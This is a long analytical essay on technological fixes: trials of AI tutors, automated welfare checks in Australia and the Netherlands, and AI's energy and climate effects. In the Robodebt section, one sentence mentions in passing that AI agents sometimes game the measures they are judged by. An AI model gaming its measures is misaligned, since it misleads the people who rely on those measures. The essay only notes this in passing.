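Li and colleagues ran the largest of the university trials, with 7,200 students at 19 universities. They helped instructors design their own uses of AI, such as exam practice, simulated business negotiations and coaches that asked questions. They randomly assigned classes to start immediately or a term later. In exams that students took without AI, scores rose by 0.32 SD (range 0.06 to 0.59). The instructors were probably more enthusiastic than average, and redesigning a course may raise scores even without AI.

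| Trial | Who directed the use | Usual form of help | Effect on scores or grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain chatbot | Set class sessions | Answers on request | 17 percent lower |
| Turkey, adapted chatbot | Set class sessions | Hints | About the same |
| Sierra Leone | Teachers, in lessons | Questions and hints | +0.26 SD in eight weeks |
| Tennessee | Set practice, but optional tutor | Hints | +0.06 to 0.08 SD in a year |
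| Maryland | Students | Direct answers | −0.29 to −0.37 SD in a term |
| 19 universities | Instructors, in their own designs | Mostly an attempt before an answer | +0.32 SD in a term |

The form of help matters, since the Turkish trial randomly varied it with the same students and material. A tutor that gives hints but withholds answers forces students to keep thinking. But the form of help alone does not explain the results, because hints produced a sizeable gain in Sierra Leone and little or none in Turkey and Tennessee.

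The larger gains came where teachers built AI into their courses. Most students don't use educational software enough to benefit when left to themselves. Researchers call this the "five-percent problem" because, as a rule of thumb, only about 5 percent of students use such software as its makers recommend. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of students met the usage target. Barshay describes another program, Goblins, which teachers in Arizona used to assign problems to their classes. Half of the roughly 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week. They scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used the program less, but they may have been more motivated.

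The quality of the tutoring seems to be a smaller obstacle than getting students to pay attention. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. People studying for an entrance test have a reason to pay attention that a 12-year-old in a remedial class may lack, and a patient human tutor can notice this and respond.

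The comparison groups and the length of the trials also differ. Many students in the Tennessee control grades were using other practice software, so the program had to outperform that software to show a benefit. The Sierra Leone trial ran for eight weeks, which is too short to show whether the gain lasts or whether students lose interest once the technology is no longer new. These explanations are plausible, but no trial has varied all of these conditions at once, so their relative importance is uncertain.

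The wider literature does not settle the matter either. Li and colleagues cite recent reports of a shortage of rigorous, long-term studies that cover a range of subjects.

### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

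The Turkish results are a good reason to keep plain chatbots out of practice sessions. But a school ban does little about homework, when children are most likely to let a chatbot do the work and no teacher is there to notice. If the ban also covers tutors that give hints in supervised lessons, it stops one of the more promising uses. Students would lose little from a short pause, given the small gains in Tennessee. The pause would be more useful if districts allowed trials in the meantime, so that they know more about what works in their own schools when they reconsider.

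### Do mathematics and reading now have a standard core?

Sarewitz and Nelson said that the teaching of reading lacked a standard technical core that researchers could improve, as they can improve a vaccine. Mathematics practice now has something close to such a core. Thousands of schools can use the same program, and its makers can see where students get stuck, revise the program, and test its parts separately. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 students in Hamilton County that compared practice software with and without AI help. Students with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly.

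Mathematics also comes close to meeting the rule about clear criteria, provided that schools judge tutors by exams students take without AI. But AI tutors do not meet the rule that the technology should embody the cause of the desired effect. A vaccine works even if the child ignores it, but a tutor works only if the student tries the problem, admits confusion and thinks about the reply. In January 2026, Khan Academy tried to make this easier by having Khanmigo open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students sent messages. Khan Academy has since redesigned the program so that the tutor takes a more active part while students practice.

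The evidence for reading is weaker. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading program for elementary school pupils. Nearly half of the pupils left to use it on their own never did, even though they had time set aside for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Encouragement from an adult raised use by one to four minutes a week but did not improve achievement. Using the program also requires some reading, which may make it hard for children this young to learn to read from it.

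AI tutors have therefore provided part of a standard core for mathematics practice, but not yet for the teaching of reading. A year-long gain over ordinary practice software would be stronger evidence, if it came in typical schools without help from researchers or the tutor's makers. The Tennessee trial came closest to testing this, but its gains were probably no larger than practice software alone would have produced.

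## Automated checks on welfare claims

Governments pay benefits largely on the basis of what claimants report. Some of these reports are wrong, and staff have time to check only a few. Automated checks are a technological fix for this problem because they are meant to reduce wrong payments without more staff or simpler rules. But people who live on benefits can't ignore a system that helps decide whether they owe money. Governments in Australia and the Netherlands wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people through national schemes that relied on automation. Amsterdam then tried to build a fair system, but stopped it after a short pilot.

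### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used a fixed rule, not AI. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink, with their tax records, as Centrelink had done for years. An earlier program found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. Under Robodebt, a computer calculated the debt and issued the notice, and officials estimated that it could send 20,000 notices a week. The government expected to recover 1.5 billion Australian dollars.

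Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave only a total for the year. If the claimant supplied nothing more detailed, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then has no work and correctly receives the full benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13. Averaging the year's $26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives $1,000 each, so the claimant appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates that the person was entitled to nothing and creates a false debt of 13 × $500, or $6,500.

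Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. People who claim benefits for part of a year have often had short or irregular jobs, so the method was least accurate for many of the people it was meant to check. Today's AI models can read payslips cheaply, but no model can work out fortnightly earnings from an annual total alone.

The notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt. Claimants had to disprove it themselves, sometimes with payslips older than the tax office asks people to keep. In 2017 a Senate committee pointed out that this gave the department a conflict of interest, because it recovered more money when people struggled to prove their earnings.

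The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. Some victims went without food and some died by suicide as a result, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Why Robodebt lasted four years

Before the scheme began, departmental lawyers advised that it did not comply with the law, but they left the advice in draft. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, recommended an evaluation before any expansion. The Senate committee wanted the scheme suspended. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case and agreed to Federal Court orders that debts based on averaging were unlawful. By September 2019 the government had spent $606 million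 to recover $785 million, and it soon had to repay most of the money it had recovered.

In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, concluded that averaging as the department used it was inaccurate and unlawful. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* stresses the finding that the conflict with social security law was known from the start. In March 2026 the national anti-corruption commission took a narrower view of individual guilt, finding that two former public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, clearing four other people and referring nobody for prosecution.

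Compensation took even longer. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about $1.87 billion, including $751 million in repayments and $112 million in compensation. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, lawyers reopened the case. In June 2026 the court approved a further $548.5 million, of which $475 million goes to about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, but about $1 billion of that is debts the government cancelled. In September 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government was preparing a law to exempt the payouts from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

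### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority later checks whether they were entitled to it. Between 2005 and 2019, the authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded the money back, often tens of thousands of euros per family. An early count was 26,000 parents, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives nearly 35,000, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

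From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past applications to give each new one a risk score. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored so high. For part of that time, the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

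The debts were so large because of the law and how officials and judges applied it. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, they lost the whole benefit. A parent who received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reduce the repayment in proportion to the error. Officials also stopped payments before they finished investigating and refused manageable repayment plans to parents they labelled fraudulent or grossly negligent.

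Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that an algorithm played "a leading role" in the scandal, which seems too strong. The model helped determine which families were harmed, but the harm was so severe mostly because of the law's all-or-nothing rule. That rule was older than the model, and officials also chose many families without the model. In 2014, for example, they stopped the benefits of some 300 parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. Under a proportionate rule, a parent wrongly selected by the model would have faced an unpleasant check and perhaps a small bill. If officials had kept the all-or-nothing rule but checked families at random, families would still have been ruined, but fewer of them would have been migrants.

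The government was slow to correct its mistakes here too. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, told her superiors that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents in the 2014 case, but they did not follow her advice. The affair became widely known in 2018. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the authority, ministers, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It promised each victim at least €30,000, but establishing who qualified and what further damage they had suffered has taken years. Palmen is now the junior minister responsible for compensation, and the work was still under way in 2026.

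### Amsterdam's safeguards

Amsterdam began developing Smart Check in 2019, partly to avoid another such scandal. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since claimants have to repay anything they receive by mistake. The city estimated that the system could save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

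In the existing process, caseworkers screen each application and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Smart Check was meant to take over the screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to each input, commissioned impact assessments, and consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a flag could not lead directly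 to a refusal. One employee checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

In March 2022 the Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, still told the city to stop the project, arguing that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but continued the project.

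The training data had a more basic weakness. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned which applications city staff had judged "investigation-worthy". That judgment is only a proxy for whether someone is entitled to benefits. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, and if staff had been harsher towards one group, the model could reproduce that bias.

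### Four ways to measure bias

Amsterdam shared the model and its documentation with journalists. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
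|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last. The measures conflict because staff judged a larger share of non-Dutch applications worth investigating. The figures imply about 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent for Dutch ones.

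If a model flagged the same share of each group, and the same share of those flags were wrong, it would wrongly flag the same number of people per 1,000 applicants in each group. But fewer non-Dutch applicants per 1,000 had nothing to investigate, so each of those applicants would be more likely to be wrongly flagged. A model that makes mistakes cannot be fair in all these ways at once unless the groups have the same rate of problems. This makes it hard to satisfy Sarewitz and Nelson's second rule, that people can judge a fix by fairly uncontroversial criteria.

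The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. In a trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, which had no consequences for applicants, that share was about 30 percent higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged.

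To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases in which applicants with a non-Western nationality had needed investigation, and more weight to cases in which they had not. It did the opposite for applicants with a Western nationality. This almost removed the gap between the two groups, though the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

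### The pilot and the decision to stop

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mainly led to more investigations, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed.

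Investigations probably increased because more than half of the past cases used for training were worth investigating, whereas the city's caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. The model therefore greatly overestimated how many applications had problems, and the city could have raised the score at which it flagged an application. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged about 15 percent of applicants and half of them were women, a 22 percent gap between men and women would arise by chance about one time in ten.

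The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' figures deserve more weight because they come from the city's own counts and are less favourable to it. But the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither account is based on results from the model and caseworkers screening the same applications.

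In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The pilot's manager had wanted about another year to improve it. The project had cost roughly €535,000. The city could stop within months because it had introduced the project in stages, whereas Robodebt had continued for more than two years after the ombudsman's report.

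The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision", since the old process was biased too. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

### How a proxy replaced the question of entitlement

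Each system used a proxy that was easy to process instead of establishing whether a person was entitled to the money. Robodebt used average income in place of actual income, the Dutch authorities treated a missing receipt as a sign of fraud, and Smart Check relied on earlier judgements by city staff. Such a proxy can help an agency decide which claims to investigate, but it becomes dangerous when the agency treats it as conclusive unless the claimant proves otherwise.

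Proving an automated finding wrong is hardest for people with irregular jobs, poor records or little knowledge of the language, many of whom depend on benefits. In Australia and in the Dutch childcare system, people who could not do so faced a debt. In Amsterdam, a wrong flag could still lead to a delayed payment and a home visit, but employees had to find a real problem before the applicant lost any benefits. This difference in procedure probably limited harm more than any adjustment to the model.

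Shifting the burden of proof also hides mistakes. In the six months after automated notices began, Robodebt issued 169,000 of them and recovered $300 million, but that sum included money from people who owed nothing and paid because they were frightened or could not find their payslips. AI agents sometimes game the measures people judge them by, but here the amount recovered was a misleading measure of success even without gaming. Officials could have found the problem by checking a few hundred randomly chosen cases against employers' payroll records.

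### The case for automated checks

Welfare claims include both fraud and honest mistakes, and overpayments can hurt the people who receive them. Agencies also process too many claims to do everything by hand. *Algoritmes getoetst*, a 2022 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit, notes that officials could not process mass applications for subsidies and benefits on time without algorithms. Australia's earlier data-matching program is a more defensible model than Robodebt, because officials treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate rather than as a debt.

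Human screening is a poor benchmark for fairness. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, and it measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to replace them. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks in the Pulitzer Center article why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a single faulty rule can affect a whole country before anyone notices, whereas caseworkers make different mistakes from one another. But a model's mistakes are easier to measure, and a city can change a model faster than it can retrain hundreds of people.

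So far, little good evidence shows that risk scoring works better than caseworkers. Amsterdam's pilot did not clearly confirm the 20 percent gain from the city's internal tests, and the city's favourable evaluation included no direct comparison. A better trial would randomly assign applications to the model or to a caseworker. Investigators would then examine the flagged cases without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. They would also examine a random sample of the unflagged cases to see what each had missed.

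Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam to end the project, has suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but do not claim them. Such an algorithm would need some of the same personal data, but a mistake would usually lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary letter.

There is little official evidence on the systems that benefit offices now use. The Algemene Rekenkamer (2022) reviewed nine Dutch government algorithms, including one that helped to assess housing benefit claims, and judged the remaining risks to be low for three and medium to high for six. Rotterdam told journalists that it had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's family benefits agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023)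 argues that Dutch policy since the childcare scandal would not prevent another one, and calls for a complete public register of algorithms and a regulator with the powers and money to enforce the rules.

A right to appeal may not be enough to win claimants' trust. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal made benefit recipients only slightly more willing to trust AI decisions. They have reason to be cautious. Robodebt's victims could also contest their debts, but they often needed payslips they no longer had.

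## AI as a remedy for climate change

People who offer AI as a remedy for climate change make two claims. One is that AI systems already in use can save energy in power grids, factories, buildings and transport. The other is that more capable systems will discover technologies that make clean energy cheap or take carbon dioxide out of the air. Engineers can measure the savings, but the discoveries are still hypothetical. AI's own electricity use is also growing fast, and by making goods and services cheaper, AI may increase activities that burn fuel.

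### Savings today and discoveries later

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in a September 2026 interview that he expected the world to use "a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years, but told anyone who wants a sustainable future to "lean into AI", according to Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026). He mentioned solar, fission, fusion and hydropower as possible solutions but didn't single one out. Others have been more specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered whether AI might design a perfect battery, Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes for carbon removal and lab-grown meat, and the investor Reid Hoffman thinks AI could help build fusion power.

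Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Build-Out Will Eventually Lower Energy Costs* (2026) reports that Huang has also predicted AI will make energy cheaper, because its demand for electricity forces companies to invest in supply. Cheaper energy would help households, but people would also use more of it, so the climate would benefit only if the new supply were clean and replaced fossil fuels.

The savings available now are less dramatic but easier to check. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites measured fuel savings of 8 to 10 percent from UPS's route-planning software, and energy savings of 8 to 40 percent from AI that manages buildings. AI also helps grid operators spot failing transformers and carry more power on existing lines.

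Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), by the investor Andrew Beebe, describes a 17-week trial in 2024 in which Google tested a system for avoiding contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft and trap heat, on 2,400 American Airlines flights across the Atlantic. Avoiding contrails should cause almost no rebound, because it saves airlines no money and so gives them no reason to fly more. Without savings, though, airlines may not do it unless somebody pays or requires them to.

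Major discoveries are plausible too, since AI can already predict the structure of proteins. But a discovery reduces emissions only when people build and use the resulting technology. People might buy a better battery on its merits, but carbon removal earns nothing unless a government or a customer agrees to pay for it.

### How much could AI save?

The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2026 that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption. That is roughly 3,600 terawatt-hours, or nearly four times the electricity the agency expects data centres to use in 2030.

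The estimate assumes that companies overcome the obstacles to using AI more widely. Energy companies told the agency that their greatest obstacle was a lack of digital skills, and many also have fragmented data or equipment that isn't connected to a network. The same report estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, the extra activity could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035. At the low end, that increase would cancel about a third of the savings, and at the high end it would exceed them. The agency adds that energy policies and technologies will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will.

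A team led by the economist Nicholas Stern gives a higher estimate in *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that AI could cut emissions from power, food and mobility by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035, according to the London School of Economics, where Stern works. The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) compares this with the 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year that AI's own electricity use could add. The comparison is conservative in one respect, because it counts electricity for all uses of AI but savings in only three sectors.

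However, the estimated savings leave out rebound. With the lowest savings and the highest added emissions, a rebound of 50 percent would cancel the benefit, since half of the 3.2 billion tonnes saved equals the 1.6 billion added. With the highest savings and the lowest added emissions, rebound would have to reach 93 percent. The studies of whole economies that Brockway and colleagues reviewed averaged 58 and 71 percent. Those figures are for energy, and rebound in emissions would be smaller where AI helps clean power replace coal. Some benefit could therefore remain despite substantial rebound, but only if companies and governments put AI to these uses. Stern and colleagues estimated what AI could save under favourable conditions and did not forecast what it will save.

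### Less energy per task, more electricity in total

According to the IEA, software and hardware improvements have cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year in recent years. A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same time. Replacing every conventional internet search with an AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use today.

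Total use has nevertheless grown quickly. Data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50 percent more, while world electricity demand grew by 3 percent. The agency expects data centres' total use to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 percent of the world's electricity, and use by AI-focused centres to triple.

This is partly because people have moved to more demanding tasks. Generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Suppose someone's 100 daily queries used 100 units of energy last year, and the same queries would use 10 units now. If an agent task that takes 1,000 times as much energy as a query replaces just one of them, the day's total is about 110 units, more than last year despite a tenfold gain in efficiency.

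In 2025, the researchers Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford applied to AI Jevons's argument that more efficient steam engines increased coal use. They warned that efficiency alone would not guarantee less environmental damage, because the result also depends on business incentives, government policy and social norms. They also argued that the debate over AI's environmental impact focuses too much on data centres and neglects how AI changes consumption elsewhere.

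Falling energy per task and a rising total do not prove backfire, which depends on how much electricity data centres would have used without the efficiency gains. Major AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. If people started using the models because they had become more useful, they might have done so anyway, and less efficient computers would have needed even more electricity to serve them. But if agents would have been too expensive to run on older chips and software, as Savery's engine was too expensive to run on coal, then efficiency created much of the demand.

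Current shortages suggest that rebound is large. The IEA reports that a lack of chips, grid connections and power equipment is limiting how fast data centres can expand. When each task takes less energy, a company that can sell more AI than its data centres can supply will use its chips for other tasks rather than switch them off, so efficiency will save little or no electricity. Over a longer period, efficiency also makes each new data centre more profitable and attracts more investment, much as Jevons described for blast furnaces. Backfire is therefore quite plausible for AI, though nobody has measured it.

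### A model of AI in offices, factories and freight

Data centres are only one place where AI affects energy use. If AI helps a factory to make goods more cheaply, the factory may use less energy for each item but make more of them. He and his co-authors modelled this effect for the United States. Their equation is

ΔE = αE[(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + E_new

ΔE is the change in a sector's energy use. E is the energy used in activities that AI could affect, and α is the share of E, from 0 to 1, in activities where companies adopt AI. η (eta) is the efficiency gain, the fraction by which AI reduces the energy needed for each unit of activity. ε (epsilon) is the fraction by which activity grows in response. E_new is the energy used by services that did not exist before AI.

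After adoption, each unit of activity needs (1 − η) times as much energy as before, and there are (1 + ε) times as many units. Multiplying the two gives the new energy use as a multiple of the old. Leaving new services aside, energy use stays the same when

(1 − η)(1 + ε) = 1, so ε = η / (1 − η)

If AI cuts the energy needed per unit of an activity by 20 percent, 25 percent growth in the activity cancels the savings (0.2/0.8 = 0.25). If the activity grows by 40 percent, total energy use rises by 12 percent (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12). If companies adopt only half of the potential, the rise is 6 percent.

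A 40 percent increase in activity is different from a 40 percent rebound. In this example, the expected saving was 20 percent but energy use rose by 12 percent, so the rebound was 1 + 12/20, or 160 percent. With a 40 percent rebound, activity would have grown by only 10 percent and energy use would have fallen by 12 percent.

He and colleagues estimated E from published scores for how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. They averaged the scores across each sector's workers and multiplied the result by the sector's energy use. They then ran the equation 10,000 times, drawing η and ε from ranges they based on earlier studies. The table gives the results in TWh of all fuels, assuming full adoption and no new services.

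| Sector | Present energy use | Energy exposed to AI | Change in energy use (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 1,990 | 1,230 | −60 (−150 to +20) |
| Industry | 5,540 | 1,320 | +370 (+140 to +640) |
| Commercial and freight transport | 3,000 | 1,000 | +330 (+120 to +590) |

The net increase is about 630 TWh, compared with the 176 TWh of electricity that American data centres used in 2023. Commercial buildings save energy because cheaper heating or scheduling does not make companies want much more office space. In industry and freight, however, He et al. expect lower costs to increase sales considerably.

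The model's main weakness is its values for ε. No one has yet estimated rebound from AI in these sectors, as the paper acknowledges, so the values are based on studies of other technologies, such as better engines and ride-hailing. The model's central results for industry and transport are also far above what most of those studies found. In both sectors, the energy exposed to AI rises by around 30 percent after an efficiency gain of about a fifth, a rebound of roughly 250 percent. The cited studies put long-run rebound at about 32 percent in road transport and 55 percent in manufacturing.

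The gap comes from two modelling choices. First, the main version treats rebound percentages as percentage growth in activity. When He and colleagues convert one measure to the other, the net increase halves to about 320 TWh. Second, they multiply the response by about 0.5 for commercial buildings and about 2 for industry and transport, to reflect how strongly customers react to lower prices. In the main version, a sector's energy use rises if this multiplier is above roughly 0.8, and the whole range they allow for industry and transport, 1.5 to 2.5, is higher than that. Energy use in these sectors therefore rises in more than 99 percent of the runs mainly because of the model's assumptions. He and colleagues say this percentage is not a probability.

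A high multiplier could still be right, because AI saves labour as well as energy. A more efficient lorry saves fuel, but a self-driving one also saves the driver's wages, so the price of freight could fall much further and demand could grow much more. Older studies of rebound from fuel efficiency would miss this. One study found that ride-hailing increased the distance vehicles drove by 50 to 150 percent. The model gives a good reason to measure energy use in factories and freight companies as they adopt AI, but it is weak evidence about how much that energy use will grow.

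Its estimate of exposed energy is also rough. AI that can help with a quarter of a factory's tasks may not affect a quarter of its energy use, since most of the energy may go into a furnace. The researchers tested a version that gave more weight to workers who operate or control energy-using equipment, and the total increase was almost the same. They left out new services because they expect these to develop over decades, beyond the period the model covers. New uses were the most important part of Jevons's argument about steam, so the long-run effect could be quite different.

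### The evidence behind companies' claims

In February 2026 the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels published *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a review of prominent claims that AI helps the climate. Only 26 percent of the claims cited published academic research, and 36 percent cited no evidence. Most of the claimed benefits came from what Ketan Joshi calls traditional AI, such as programs that classify images, rather than from chatbots and other generative AI. Joshi found no consumer chatbot or similar tool that had produced a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions.

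Joshi, an analyst and advocate for clean energy, accuses technology companies of using the good reputation of older, less energy-hungry AI to justify data centres that will mostly do other work. His counts are useful evidence of how carelessly companies make their case. They are weaker evidence of whether AI saves energy, because a company can be right without citing a source, and an academic paper can overestimate a saving.

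One reply is that data centres produce too little carbon dioxide to outweigh even modest savings. The IEA expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 percent of emissions from the world's electricity sector. Those emissions would equal about a ninth of the lowest saving that Stern and colleagues consider possible.

The reply depends on the low figure for emissions, which others dispute. Joshi cites a forecast by BloombergNEF, an energy research company, that data centres will increase the power sector's emissions by 10 percent over the coming decade. Estimates may differ partly because analysts count emissions from old power stations differently. If a coal plant stays open because of new data centres, analysts could attribute all of its extra emissions to the data centres, or only the data centres' share of the grid's average emissions. In the United States,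 some electricity companies already cite demand from data centres as a reason to keep coal plants running. Developers are also planning gas plants beside their data centres, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of this on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Technology companies also pay for clean power. They signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts to buy renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Their conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts by April 2026. The renewable contracts are stronger evidence, since many of the reactors may never be built. Even Google, which Beebe says has worked harder than its peers to obtain clean power, emitted over 50 percent more greenhouse gas in 2024 than five years earlier.

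Even if AI prevents more emissions than data centres produce, those savings may not depend on all of the data centres. Route planning and building controls worked before the current boom, and a company can use them without generating any video. Joshi's distinction is therefore important, although it may become less clear as companies use generative AI to write control software or run factories. A fair assessment would compare the savings from each use of AI with the electricity it requires.

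### Does faith in technology deter other action?

The hope that AI will solve climate change could do harm by deterring other action, even if AI uses little energy. Voters and governments might put off carbon taxes, insulation or changes in travel because they expect a discovery to make these measures unnecessary.

Fabian Dablander of the London School of Economics and his colleagues asked more than 9,000 scientists and other academics in 115 countries whether "advances in technology will largely solve the problems caused by climate change". A little over a quarter agreed and 44 percent disagreed, according to Daily Baltic's *Tech-optimistic scientists are less likely to act on climate* (2026). Those who agreed were 23 percent less likely than their more sceptical colleagues to sign petitions or join demonstrations, and 18 percent less likely to make large changes in their own lives, such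 as flying less. These differences are relative, so if 40 of every 100 sceptics had signed a petition or joined a demonstration, about 31 of every 100 optimists would have done so.

An earlier version of the paper, *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions*, gave larger differences of 28 and 20 percent. The published paper, as quoted in *"Tech Optimism" Vs. Realistic Hope* (Ball, 2026), also reports that civic action was 3.2 percentage points lower for each one-unit increase in faith in technology. Most optimists who would otherwise have taken part presumably still do.

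The survey shows a correlation, and several other explanations are possible. Dablander (2025) describes the method as "causally informed" regression, meaning the researchers chose which factors to adjust for based on a theory of what affects what. This works only if the theory is right and the survey measured every important factor. Faith in technology was more common among scientists with right-wing views, and some of their reasons for avoiding demonstrations may have nothing to do with technology. The cause could also run the other way, if people who don't want to give up flying come to believe that engineers will make it unnecessary. The researchers emailed more than 250,000 academics and fewer than 4 percent replied, so people already active on climate may be overrepresented.

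*Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change* found a similar pattern among the general public in a survey of 23,395 people in the Netherlands. It estimates that believing in a purely technological solution makes people 18.7 percent less likely to be willing to give 1 percent of their household income to address climate change. The effect was much smaller among people on the political right, few of whom were willing to pay in any case. This estimate also relies on statistical adjustment, and people who say they would pay may not do so. Neither survey asked about AI in particular. A more convincing experiment would show randomly chosen people a hopeful report about AI and the climate, then measure whether they donate less or sign fewer petitions than people who read about something else.

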